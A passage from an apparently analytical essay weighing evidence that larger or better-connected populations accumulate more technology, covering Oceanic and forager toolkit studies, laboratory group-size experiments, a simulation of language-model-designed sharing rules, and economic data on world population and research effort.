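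By this method Tasmania looks less unusual. In *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) count 11 food-getting tools with 14 parts for the Tasmanians. The Tiwi of northern Australia had 10 tools with 16 parts, the people of Groote Eylandt 15 with 34, and the Arrernte of the central desert 16 with 42. None had the hundreds of extra tools that Henrich credited to the mainland, although his count included other kinds of tools. But the Tiwi and the people of Groote Eylandt also lived on islands, so their small toolkits are not evidence against an effect of isolation. The Arrernte, the only mainlanders of the four, had three times as many parts as the Tasmanians.

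### Fishing tools in Oceania

The best-known comparison supporting the population-size hypothesis is Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd's *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010). They counted the tools that ten Pacific island societies used for fishing and gathering shellfish, and recorded each society's historical population and whether it had high or low contact with other islands. Islands suit this comparison because the sea separates populations clearly and limits how much they learn from each other. The data are public, and RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, describes the variables.

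| Society | Population | Contact | Tools | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | high | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau, Fiji | 7,400 | high | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | high | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | high | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | low | 28 | 6.6 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | high | 55 | 5.4 |
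| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 | 6.6 |

In a straight-line fit to the logarithms of population and number of tools, the number of tools rises as the 0.27 power of population. The fit predicts 1.9 times as many tools for a society ten times as large, and 1.2 times as many for one twice as large. The average tool also has about 29 per cent more parts for each tenfold increase in population.

With only ten societies, the slope is uncertain. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.43, so a tenfold larger population might have from 1.3 to 2.7 times as many tools. The result does not depend on Hawaii alone, although Hawaii has almost sixteen times the population of the next-largest society. Without Hawaii, the slope rises to 0.34 and the interval widens but still just excludes zero. If Malekula, the smallest society, is also left out, the slope falls to 0.25, and the remaining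 eight societies are too few to distinguish it from zero. Individual societies can also be far from the fitted line. Chuuk and the Trobriand Islands had similar populations and both had high contact with other islands, yet Chuuk had 40 tools and the Trobriands had 19.

Four of the five high-contact societies had more tools than the line predicts, and four of the five low-contact societies had fewer. The collective brain argument predicts a difference in this direction, but a split at least this favourable would occur by chance about one time in ten. Kline and Boyd found that the relation between population and number of tools held after they allowed for how thoroughly ethnographers had studied each society and for the risk of food shortage, but a regression on ten cases can adjust for only one or two such factors at a time.

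### Hunter-gatherers and environmental risk

The main rival explanation for toolkit size is environmental risk. The archaeologist Robin Torrence argued that people who may go hungry if a hunt fails have good reason to make specialised tools, and specialised tools usually have more parts. Groups that often move camp may also keep fewer tools because they have to carry them.

In 2005 the archaeologist Mark Collard and colleagues tested population, risk, diet and mobility together in 20 hunter-gatherer groups from around the world. Only their two measures of risk predicted the number of tools and parts. These were effective temperature, which estimates how warm a place is at the start and end of its growing season, and annual plant growth. Dwight Read reanalysed the same groups with other forms of regression and also found that risk mattered most, while mobility had some effect and population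 had none. When Collard and colleagues enlarged the sample to 49 groups, population correlated with some features of toolkits worldwide, but the correlation disappeared once they controlled for risk and mobility.

The largest forager study, *Risk, mobility or population size?* (Collard, Buchanan and colleagues, 2013), compared 85 groups in western North America as they lived in the early period of contact with Europeans. It used a checklist of 99 items and techniques, only 22 of which concerned getting food. Each group had between 20 and 53 of the 99. Groups with less rain in the driest month had more, and this rainfall accounted for 13 per cent of the variation. Larger populations had slightly fewer, but this correlation was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In the 59 groups with data on movement, the distance that people moved each year made no difference.

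If its population figures are right, this study rules out a population effect anything like the near-doubling in Oceania. In its fullest model, which allows for language family and the presence of specialist traders, a tenfold larger population goes with 7 per cent fewer traits, with a 95 per cent interval from about 17 per cent fewer to 3 per cent more. The estimated effect of a tenfold increase in dry-month rainfall is almost the same, about 8 per cent fewer traits, but it is precise enough to exclude zero. The evidence therefore favours risk over population less strongly than a comparison of their statistical significance suggests.

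The checklist may also have hidden some differences. For fishing nets, the researchers turned a three-step scale into two traits, one for groups with only small hand nets and one for groups with gill nets and seines. A group with the more advanced nets scored one point, the same as a group with only hand nets. Such a count is a better measure of how many kinds of things people did than of how well they did them.

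Later statements on Read's side are stronger than the evidence. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* rejects the Oceanic and Tasmanian evidence. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) asserts that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools support the risk hypothesis and contradict Henrich's kind of model. But Collard's own group had found an exception in the Pacific Northwest, where people on the riskier inland plateau did not have the richer toolkits that the hypothesis predicts. The 2020 paper also accepts that population and complexity can rise together under some conditions, through a different mechanism from the one Henrich described.

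### Farmers and herders

Societies that produce their food show almost the reverse pattern. *Risk of Resource Failure and Toolkit Variation in Small-Scale Farmers and Herders* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2012) found that none of its measures of risk predicted the toolkits of 45 farming and herding groups. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) tested whether population predicted toolkits in 40 such groups, from small Pacific islands to Korea and Vietnam, counting every tool for growing, gathering, processing or storing food. Population accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the number of parts. It remained the only significant predictor when the analysis included rainfall and temperature. The published coefficients are in standard deviations,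 so they do not show how many more tools a tenfold larger population had.

These results carry some weight because they come from the same researchers who had found no effect among foragers. Collard and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference. Farming may itself change what limits a toolkit. Foragers may have stronger customs of sharing information, which would make up for their small populations. Population may also matter only above some threshold, perhaps near 12,000 people, the size of the largest forager group in their earlier sample. The Oceanic data give slight evidence against a threshold. Seven of the ten societies had fewer than 12,000 people, and the slope among those seven is 0.34, at least as steep as in the full set, though seven cases are too few to establish that slope.

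Division of labour is another possible explanation. Vaesen and colleagues point out that larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith can master techniques that a household cannot. Neither Kline and Boyd nor Collard and colleagues controlled for this. Henrich's side replies that specialisation is partly a result of larger populations, so controlling for it would remove part of the effect under study. That reply is reasonable if the question is whether population matters at all, but it does not help to show that population works by supplying better people to copy, which is the mechanism in Henrich's equation.

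### Which population to count

In the 2016 exchange, Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population against at least one rival explanation, with two in favour and six against. Henrich and colleagues answered that several of the six reused much the same data, and that one tested nothing. That study, of why people on the Californian coast gave up fishing nets for hooks and lines between about 950 and 700 years ago, concluded that the change was too fast, and the hooks too new, to be explained by a gradual loss of skill. Another of the six found that the variety of stone points in Texas over some 12,000 years followed global temperature rather than population. These two studies provide separate evidence, but the other four come from one growing worldwide sample and one North American one, so the count of six to two overstates the case against population.

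The main dispute is over what the population figures measure. The models use the number of people who share techniques, whereas the forager studies used headcounts of the groups that ethnographers happened to describe. The North American sample treats nine Shoshone and four Paiute groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried, raided together and met for yearly rituals. The Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California shared a shell currency. Henrich and colleagues compare treating such connected groups as separate to counting the tools in American cities and finding no more in large cities than in small ones.

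The headcounts are also doubtful. Henrich and colleagues compared 15 of them with another researcher's census estimates and found that only one matched. The figures for the Hupa were 1,000 and 1,475, while those for the Mono Lake Paiute were 170 and 7,032. On a logarithmic scale, the two sets correlate at only 0.30, or 0.65 without the Mono Lake Paiute. If the alternative estimates are right, errors of this size would shrink the apparent effect of population to between a quarter and a little over half of its true value. But a quarter of the Oceanic slope would still predict 16 per cent more traits for a tenfold larger population, well above the 3 per cent that the North American data allow. Bad headcounts alone probably do not explain the missing effect, so contact between groups is the more important objection.

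Collard's group tried to account for contact between societies. They allowed for specialist traders and checked whether neighbouring groups had similar numbers of traits, and found that they did not. Henrich and colleagues rightly call this check uninformative, because one group could have ten tools and its neighbour the same ten plus ten more. Another study of many of the same peoples compared the items themselves and found that neighbours had more in common, even after it allowed for ecology. Collard's group also note that Pacific islanders made long voyages to trade and visit, so the Oceanic societies were not isolated either.

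Collard and colleagues have a better argument from ecology. Foragers tend to have more complex technology where the land produces less food. Miscounted populations could therefore hide a positive effect of population size only if the true populations were larger in poor environments, but foragers live at higher densities in productive ones. This argument is persuasive about the number of people but less so about contact between groups, because people in poor environments may travel further and keep up ties with more distant groups.

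*Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* (Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues, 2023) simulated groups that invent tools, lose them and occasionally exchange a migrant. An isolated group of 200 people had 40 tools on average. A group of the same size that had a neighbour of 400 people, and exchanged only a few migrants with it per thousand time steps, had about 135, as many as an isolated group of 367 would have. About 55 of those tools were unique to it, so two groups with quite different toolkits may still have got much of their technology from each other. The simulation shows that rare contact could hide a real effect of population size, though not that it did so in North America. This possibility is also hard to test, because ethnographers would record little evidence of contact this rare.

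### Shared ancestry and reverse causation

Related societies inherit tools from common ancestors, so they are not fully independent cases. The North American study accounted for this using language families, but the study of 40 farming and herding groups did not. Shared ancestry cannot explain the whole pattern in Oceania. Among three Polynesian societies with a common origin, the number of tools still rises with population, from 22 in Tikopia to 55 in Tonga and 71 in Hawaii.

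Better tools may also increase population, because they feed more people. Powell, Shennan and Thomas mentioned such feedback when they presented their model of migration but left it out of their simulations. In the Oceanic data, a line that predicts population from tools has a slope of 2.4, so for this effect to produce the correlation by itself, twice as many fishing tools would have to let an island support about five times as many people. That seems far too much for societies that also lived on crops. Weaker feedback could still make the 0.27 slope too steep. So could island size, since a large island supports more people and may also have more kinds of coast to fish. A comparison of societies at one moment cannot separate these effects.

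### Toolkits that lag behind population

In *On the Absence of a Correlation between Population Size and 'Toolkit Size' in Ethnographic Hunter-Gatherers* (2018), Kenichi Aoki, who builds mathematical models of culture, explains why population size might affect toolkits without producing a correlation among foragers. He blames much of the confusion on the fact that many of the models predict how well people perform a skill, while the field studies count tools. When he modelled the number of cultural traits directly, larger populations had more of them under every form of copying he considered, including copying parents, copying at random and following the majority. This weakens the objection that the effect depends on learners finding the best teacher, at least for tool counts.

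But Aoki's prediction assumes that every population has stayed the same size long enough for its toolkit to stop growing or shrinking. In two of the three scenarios he proposes to explain the missing correlation, populations change in size. Toolkits could be slow to adjust to such changes. In the simulation by Ben-Oren and colleagues, with the settings they used, an isolated group of 200 needs about 1,400 time steps to close half the gap between its present toolkit and the one it can sustain, and a group of 2,000 needs about 14,000. If a step is roughly a year, a people who lost half their number to an epidemic would still have had the toolkit of the larger population when an ethnographer counted them.

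### From the number of tools to the rate of discovery

Even a reliable slope would reveal little about discovery, because the number of tools depends on both how fast a population invents them and how often it loses them. In the same simulation, a population ten times as large invents tools ten times as fast and loses each existing tool a tenth as often, so it ends up with a hundred times as many. The real slope in Oceania is far shallower, but it too could combine both effects. If the rate of invention rises as N^λ, where N is the population, and the chance of losing any given tool falls as N^(−d), then the number of tools eventually settles at a level that rises as N^(λ+d). A slope of 0.27 could mean that larger populations invent more and lose each tool just as often, or that they invent no more and only lose tools less often.

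The economists' formula assumes that nobody forgets anything. Even if that were true, the slope would estimate the returns parameter, r, rather than λ by itself, and only if every society had been developing its tools for the same length of time. But people reached Hawaii long after Tonga and brought their tools with them.

Languages provide one of the few comparisons that separate gains from losses. Henrich and colleagues cite work on Polynesian vocabulary which found that larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster. This suggests that population size can affect both gains and losses, but a new word for an old thing need not be an improvement, and coining it doesn't require solving a harder problem. For technology, tool counts provide at best an estimate of how many techniques a population of a given size holds. In Oceania, a population ten times larger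 holds a little less than twice as many. To learn how additional inventors affect the rate of discovery, researchers would need dated inventions from societies whose populations changed. *Complexity and technological evolution* found no dataset adequate to test even whether technology grows more complex over time.

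## Laboratory groups of different sizes and networks

In a laboratory, experimenters can control how many people work on a problem and who sees whose work, and they can record every improvement. The human groups have at most 16 members, so they are a poor guide to what thousands of researchers would achieve. They are more useful for finding out why adding people helps with some tasks and not others.

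### Group size

Maxime Derex and colleagues published the best-known experiment on group size in 2013. According to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores, they divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. After watching a demonstration, each player drew either a simple tool, an arrowhead, or a complex one, a fishing net, in each of 15 rounds. The game scored each drawing by how much food the tool would catch. Players saw their teammates' scores after each round and, according to Wilks (2022), could then choose one player to learn from.

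Most players began with tools worse than the demonstration. By the end, the groups of 8 and 16 had matched or surpassed it. Those two sizes did about equally well, although in Henrich's equation every doubling of group size adds the same amount of skill. Either size matters less than the equation implies, or the best players were running out of ways to improve their drawings.

Larger groups were also less likely to abandon the fishing net. The table gives the number of groups in which everyone was drawing arrowheads at the end. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) estimated that a player working alone would have an 80 per cent chance of drawing arrowheads. The last column applies that chance to each player independently.

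| Group size | Number of groups | Groups with only arrowheads | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The observed numbers are close to the expected ones. A group of 16 usually kept the net because at least one member was likely to be drawing one, even if each member was no more likely to do so than someone in a pair. Derex found that individuals in larger groups drew nets more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

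Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse in terms of individual performance. They argue that if members of large groups had been as good with nets as members of small ones, fewer large groups would have ended with arrowheads alone than did. The results for pairs, for example, imply that each member had a 73 per cent chance of drawing arrowheads. At that rate, between four and five of the 36 larger groups should have ended with arrowheads alone, but eight did.

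Derex replies that such estimates are valid only if group members choose independently, and people who copy one another don't. The objection is fair, but Derex's own calculation also multiplies individual chances as if players chose independently. There are too few data to show whether each member of a large group contributed slightly more or slightly less than a member of a small group. Either way, the large groups kept the complex tool more often. Total research output can likewise rise while output per researcher falls.

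Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues published another positive result in 2014. They used chains of learners, in which each generation of participants sees what the previous generation produced, attempts the task and then leaves. The tasks were editing an image on a computer and tying knots. Some learners could see the work of one predecessor and others the work of five. Derex and Mesoudi report in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* that techniques were more likely to improve, and less likely to deteriorate, when learners could see the work of more predecessors.

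Two experiments with paper planes found no such benefit. Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, ran 30 chains of ten people. Each person spent five minutes watching one, two or three others build planes, then five minutes folding one from a single sheet, and earned ten pence for every metre it flew. Planes improved along the chains when people watched one or two predecessors, but the improvement was not statistically significant when they watched three. The three conditions did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment is better evidence that extra predecessors brought no large benefit than that they did harm.

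The evidence of harm comes from *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), a larger version of the experiment with 543 students and eight generations. Learners studied planes made by one, two or four predecessors for 90 seconds each. Other participants built eight planes in a row alone. Between the first generation and the last, flights became 1.21 metres longer in chains with one predecessor, 0.22 metres longer in those with two, and 0.23 metres shorter in those with four. People working alone gained 1.38 metres. The larger groups started ahead, because the best of four first attempts usually flies further than a single attempt, but their successors failed to build on that lead.

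### Why the results differ

Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, by four research teams, in which larger groups did better, and cite two exceptions. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

Learners could see scores in all four experiments above, so the plane builders in Fay and colleagues' experiment knew which design had flown furthest. But they had to study every plane in turn, including the bad ones. In the arrowhead game, by contrast, players studied one person's work at a time. Muthukrishna's knot-tiers could have watched all five predecessors, but Fay and colleagues point out that they overwhelmingly chose to watch just one.

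Learning from several predecessors takes attention and memory. People can hold about four items in working memory, and Fay and colleagues estimate that a plane, its flight distance and the way to fold it take up at least three. They measured how closely learners copied by rating the similarity of photographed planes from successive generations on a scale from 0 to 9. Learners in every condition copied the better planes more closely, so they were still selective. But similarity fell by about a third of a point for each additional predecessor, which made it about one point lower with four predecessors than with one. Caldwell and Millen suspect a similar problem in their experiment, where a new participant replaced an old one every 100 seconds in the largest groups and the planes on display changed just as fast.

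The photographs do not prove that imperfect memory was the cause. Planes in the larger groups also had more folds, perhaps because learners were combining designs. A hybrid resembles each of its sources less, even if the builder remembers both perfectly. Fay and colleagues mention this possibility, and also compare their result to brainstorming groups, which produce fewer ideas per person as they grow because members have to coordinate. That comparison is less convincing, since the plane builders worked separately.

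Paper planes may also be too easy to make for group size to matter. With only one person to copy, Henrich's equation reduces to the average copying error, −a + 0.577b, and the model predicts that small populations lose skill only if this is negative. The average error was positive in the chains with one predecessor, where the average plane flew about 0.17 metres further than the one its builder had studied. People working alone improved just as much, though they had eight attempts instead of one. People could therefore learn to fold a decent plane without a population to learn from, whereas players in the arrowhead game usually did worse than the demonstration at first and needed good teammates to catch up.

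An easy task explains why the small groups improved but not why the large ones didn't. In the equation, copying the best of four people instead of just one adds 1.39b to each generation's progress, however easy the task is. Yet the chains with four predecessors made no progress. Poorer copying must have cancelled this benefit, or learners did not favour the best plane strongly enough to receive it.

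The scores may also have been a less reliable guide to a plane's quality than they looked. Fay and colleagues found that a plane's longest throw correlated at 0.89 with the average of its other two, so distances were consistent. But the same person made all three throws, and some of the distance came from the thrower's arm. A learner who copied a strong thrower's mediocre plane would gain nothing. In the arrowhead game, by contrast, the computer scored the drawing itself. How much of a method learners can see also matters. In one experiment in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, some players could see the full combination of resources behind an item and reproduced it easily, while others had to infer the missing parts, and this strongly affected how much they accumulated.

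In the plane experiments, a larger group meant both more people making planes and more planes for each learner to study. The harm that Fay and colleagues found came from giving learners more planes to study, and a group that passed on only its best plane might have avoided it. These experiments are therefore better evidence about connectedness than about population size.

Even the positive experiments do not test Henrich's model directly. As Derex and Mesoudi note, most of them let learners combine ideas from several people, while in the model each learner copies one person. Combining ideas certainly contributed to some of the gains, including those in Muthukrishna's experiment. That supports the broader collective brain argument, but it makes a and b hard to estimate from the results.

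### Keeping two lines of work alive

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, kept group size at six and varied only who could see whose work. Their 144 participants played a game in which they looked for a remedy for a virtual virus. A player starts with six ingredients and combines three at a time. Each of the 56 possible combinations earns a score. One of them also gives the player a new ingredient, A1, and another gives B1, which is equally valuable. The best remedy that uses A1 yields A2, and the best one that uses A2 yields A3. B1 leads to B2 and B3 in the same way.

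Scores rise at each step, so a player who already has A2 loses points by going back to look for B1. But a player can discover A4 or B4 only by combining A3 with B3, and these remedies score higher than anything on either path alone.

In the 12 fully connected groups, each player saw the other five players' remedies after each of 72 trials. Derex and Boyd divided each of the other 12 groups into three pairs. For the first 36 trials, players in these groups saw only their partner's remedies. The experimenters then moved one player at a time into another pair for three trials and back, until every player had made one visit.

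Half of the fully connected groups discovered A3 and a third discovered B3, but none discovered both. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups discovered both, and all seven then combined them. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 experiments.

The fully connected groups failed because they agreed too early. When someone discovered a useful ingredient, the players who could see it adopted it within two trials in almost 70 per cent of cases. If everyone can see everything, the first discovery soon puts all six players on the same path. These groups found their best remedy after 35 trials on average and did not develop an alternative in the remaining half of the game. They scored higher than the partly connected groups early on, so full communication would have looked better if the experiment had stopped at trial 35.

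Keeping people apart did not guarantee diversity. In three of the partly connected groups, a quarter of the total, all three pairs happened to take the same path. That is exactly the share expected if each pair had chosen at random. In two other groups, the pairs started on different paths, but during visits they saw that one pair was ahead, and the others switched to its path before anyone had finished the other one. Derex and Boyd conclude that separation helps only if groups produce discoveries faster than the discoveries spread between them.

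Derex and Boyd designed the game so that further progress required both paths, which means the experiment cannot show how often real research has that structure. Their examples from technology include the wheelbarrow, which combines a wheel with a lever, and the bench vise, which combines a lever with a screw. Players also earned a bonus for their own cumulative score, which encouraged early agreement because exploring a neglected path cost them money. A manager who wanted both A3 and B3 could have assigned three players to each path, and full communication might then have done no harm. The experiment shows what happens when people choose for themselves what to work on and can see who is doing best.

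### How much contact is best

*Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) also supports an intermediate amount of contact. In its model, populations accumulate the most culture when they are neither fully mixed nor highly fragmented. Derex and Mesoudi explain this as a balance between keeping techniques and keeping groups different enough to have something to combine. Adding either people or contact protects techniques from loss, but adding contact also makes people more alike.

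*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* gives an example from the field. The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, use 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knows all of them. Different camps know different plants, and people exchange some of this knowledge when they meet. Knowledge can evidently stay divided among people in regular contact. This observation cannot show whether the BaYaka would know fewer plants if they had more contact.

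A 2007 computer simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman had reached a similar conclusion about problem solving. Simulated workers copied the best solution among their contacts if it was better than their own, and otherwise tried a small change to their own. When a problem had only one good solution, and small improvements always led towards it, dense networks did best. When a problem had many partial solutions that no small change could improve, dense networks were ahead at first but settled on a mediocre solution. Sparse networks took longer to agree and ended with a better one.

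Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite in a 2012 experiment with people, in which better-connected groups did better. Participants searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding spot. The map had several peaks of different heights, so a group could get stuck on a low one. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference in results to the task. Mason and Watts's players could move to any point on the map at any time, so one lucky move could lead a whole group to a higher peak, and in a well-connected group everyone soon heard about it. In the remedy game, players had to find B1 and B2 before they could reach B3.

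This explanation also accounts for the result of the simulation, where workers could change their solutions only a little at a time. It suggests that dense communication is best when people can easily abandon a poor approach, and risky when a rival approach needs long development before it produces good results. Research includes both kinds of problem. Choosing a good setting for an existing program resembles the map, while developing a new method that performs badly for its first year resembles the second path in the remedy game.

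Derex and Mesoudi add two conditions under which dense networks may be better even for cumulative work. The first is that some skills are so hard to learn that people need repeated demonstrations from several others, which an occasional visitor can't provide. The second is that the value of a new method may be uncertain. Players in laboratory games usually see accurate scores, so seeing a better solution once is enough to persuade them. Outside the laboratory, people may need to see several others succeed with an unproven method before they adopt it. The best amount of contact therefore probably depends on how hard a technique is to copy and to judge, and sparse networks have their clearest advantage when both are easy.

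### Sending each agent what it lacks

The networks in these experiments determine who communicates with whom regardless of what anyone has discovered. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, tested rules that take account of what each member knows. They simulated groups of ten agents playing a version of Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players combine elements, such as fire and water, to make new ones, such as steam. Each agent starts with fire, water, earth and air, and tries one combination per turn for 150 turns. A group's score is the number of elements, out of 720, that at least one member discovers.

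Most of the agents were simple programs that imitate human players. Their formula, taken from earlier psychological research, favours combinations likely to produce elements with many further uses. Agents remember their own attempts, and a sharing rule determines which of these memories go to which other agents. An agent that receives a memory can borrow its elements for the next turn, but must make an element itself to keep it. Each agent can take in at most 20 memories per turn, so when a rule sends everything to everyone, most of the memories sent go unused.

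Colas and colleagues first tried five standard schemes: no sharing, fixed pairs, pairs with occasional visits like those in Derex and Boyd's experiment, a random network, and a scheme that sent every agent 20 random memories per turn. All five produced between 66 and 70 elements from the group's 1,500 attempts. The standard ways of sharing barely helped in this game, although sharing had improved the results of AI agents writing chip programs in *AReaL-RSI*. An extended set of ten schemes, including small-world networks and a schedule that alternated solitary work with broadcasts, also fell far short of the best of the new rules.

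Colas and colleagues searched for those rules by having a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, write candidates as short computer programs. They tested each program in 30 simulated games, gave the model some of the earlier programs with their scores, and asked it for an improvement or a different approach. They ran this search five times, for 200 rounds each, and kept the best program from each run. These five programs beat the best standard scheme by 33 per cent on average, and the top one beat it by 37 per cent. Their lead was almost as large when the games ran for 300 turns, twice as long as in the search.

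The winning programs all choose memories according to which agents already know what. Several send only discoveries that few agents have made, and some favour elements that have already proved useful as ingredients. One program divides the agents into four groups. For the first 60 per cent of the game, it reserves up to 16 of each agent's 20 places for memories from that agent's own group. After that it reserves only eight, leaving the rest for discoveries from elsewhere. This resembles the separation and later contact in Derex and Boyd's experiment, except that the program also chooses which discoveries pass between groups.

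The researchers then tested whether the choice of memories caused the gain. They took 100 of the best programs and replayed each one's schedule, with the same senders, recipients, times and numbers of memories, but picked the memories at random. The average score fell from 88 elements to 67, about the same as with no sharing. The same change made almost no difference to 100 of the worst programs. The amount of new information that agents received also did not predict how well a program performed.

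This is strong evidence that the content of messages mattered in the game, but weaker evidence against networks in general. All the standard schemes with sharing sent random memories, many of which were failed attempts or things the recipient already knew. By contrast, people in Derex and Boyd's experiment saw scores and picked out what was useful. Part of the 37 per cent therefore reflects the low value of random messages, and a standard network whose members shared their best discoveries would have been harder to beat.

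The results also give little support to the idea that the programs succeeded by keeping agents different from one another. Across about a thousand independently written programs, the strongest predictor of success was a preference for recent discoveries, with a correlation of 0.64. Success correlated only weakly with differences in what agents knew, at −0.10 early in the game and +0.12 late. Colas and colleagues interpret this change as isolation followed by sharing, but isolation should increase early differences, and the better programs slightly reduced them.

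The five winning programs also worked for agents that the search had not used. When Gemini 3.0 Flash itself played the game, using its elements and memories to decide what to try next, the programs improved results by 16 per cent over the standard schemes. The gain may have been smaller because a language model's training already covers much of how things like fire and water interact, and may even have included the game's recipes. The model can also pick out the useful items in a random batch of memories. In mixed groups the gain was 24 per cent.

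The advantage of the programs grew with group size, from 17 per cent with six agents to 49 per cent with 20, although the search had used only groups of ten. If the number of discoveries rises as a power of group size, these figures imply a power about 0.2 higher with the new programs than with the standard schemes. If that difference continued at larger sizes, it would multiply the output of a group a thousand times larger by four. But the estimate covers only a threefold range of sizes, in a game with fixed rules where a central program can inspect everything that every agent knows. Colas and colleagues have not tested the programs on human groups or on more open-ended problems.

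## Growth in the number of human researchers

Economists have studied increases in population and research effort far larger than any laboratory could arrange. Their evidence comes from the whole of human history, the expansion of modern research, and sudden migrations of many scientists to another country. It covers thousands or millions of people, but nobody controlled what else was changing at the time.

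### World population and technology

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. This corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0 in the economists' formula, with the whole population as R. Kremer also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, so population grew in step with technology. Together these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so each doubling should take half as long as the one before.

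Kremer's population figures, which come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, roughly follow this pattern until the 1960s. In 10,000 BC about 4 million people were alive, and the population was growing by 0.0045 per cent a year. By 1960 the population had risen about 750-fold, to 3 billion, and its growth rate about 450-fold, to 2 per cent a year. That year three engineers extrapolated a similar curve and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Growth slowed instead because, as Kremer explains, people above a certain income tend to have fewer children as they get richer.

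Population and technology accelerated together, but technology might have sped up by itself, with population merely following. Kremer answers that this theory fits the historical record only if each doubling of technology makes technology's growth rate about eight times as high. Technology doubled in the decades after the Second World War without such a jump. This is a good answer to a theory in which the same relationship holds throughout history, but Kremer concedes that technology could have driven its own growth strongly in the past and only weakly now.

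Comparing modern countries would not settle whether larger populations innovate more, because ideas cross borders. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but uses inventions from all over the world. Kremer therefore looked for regions that had no contact with one another. Rising seas at the end of the ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions all began with similar technology and the same population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster.

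By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities, farming and elaborate calendars, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to land area, the technology ranking of the four inhabited regions would match their size ranking by chance one time in 24. With Flinders Island included, the chance would be one in 120.

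Kremer also used the model to predict each region's population density in 1500, after choosing a value for human inventiveness that made the prediction correct for the Old World.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
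| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are close, but the one for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. The value for inventiveness is also more than six times what the growth of world population implies. Because growth leads to faster growth in this model, raising that value by 1 per cent would make the Old World's population infinite before 1500. Such a sensitive model can match almost any density, so the main evidence is the ranking of four or five places.

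The ranking has other possible explanations. A larger landmass has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more deposits of metal, which would help its people even if they were few. Contact with other peoples may also have mattered more than population size. The sea separated Britain from the continent around 5500 BC, and Kremer notes that immigrants brought farming to Britain only around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. Kremer counts this in favour of the model, but it is equally good evidence that contact matters.

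The population figures are another weakness. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane considers many of the atlas's estimates little more than guesses. He observes that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy. If they assumed that places with better technology held more people, their figures already contain part of the relationship that Kremer wanted to test.

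Kremer had argued that errors in the population estimates would bias the results against the theory, because an estimate that is too low for one date makes the growth that follows look too fast. This holds only if the errors are random, not if they follow from a theory. Kremer replied that the atlas's estimates seem to reflect a different theory, in which population levels off after each great invention. Three other sets of estimates give similar results, and no plausible correction would remove the acceleration. But the exact relationship between population and its growth rate, on which any estimate of λ depends, is much less certain.

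### More researchers without faster growth

Records of modern research are far better, and they show a different pattern. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with progress in several fields. They usually measured effort by dividing research spending by the average pay of male university graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. For medicine, they measured effort by the number of clinical trials or scientific papers, and progress by the years of life saved by falling death rates. The table shows some of their results, with the last column calculated from the other two.

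| Field | Period | Effort multiplied by | Progress per unit of effort divided by | Rate of progress multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 0.6 |
| Heart disease (trials) | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | 1.0 |
| Breast cancer (trials) | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 | 0.7 |
| All cancers (trials) | 1975–2006 | 14 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
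| Sales of 149 US companies | 1980s–2010s | 14 | 40 | 0.3 |

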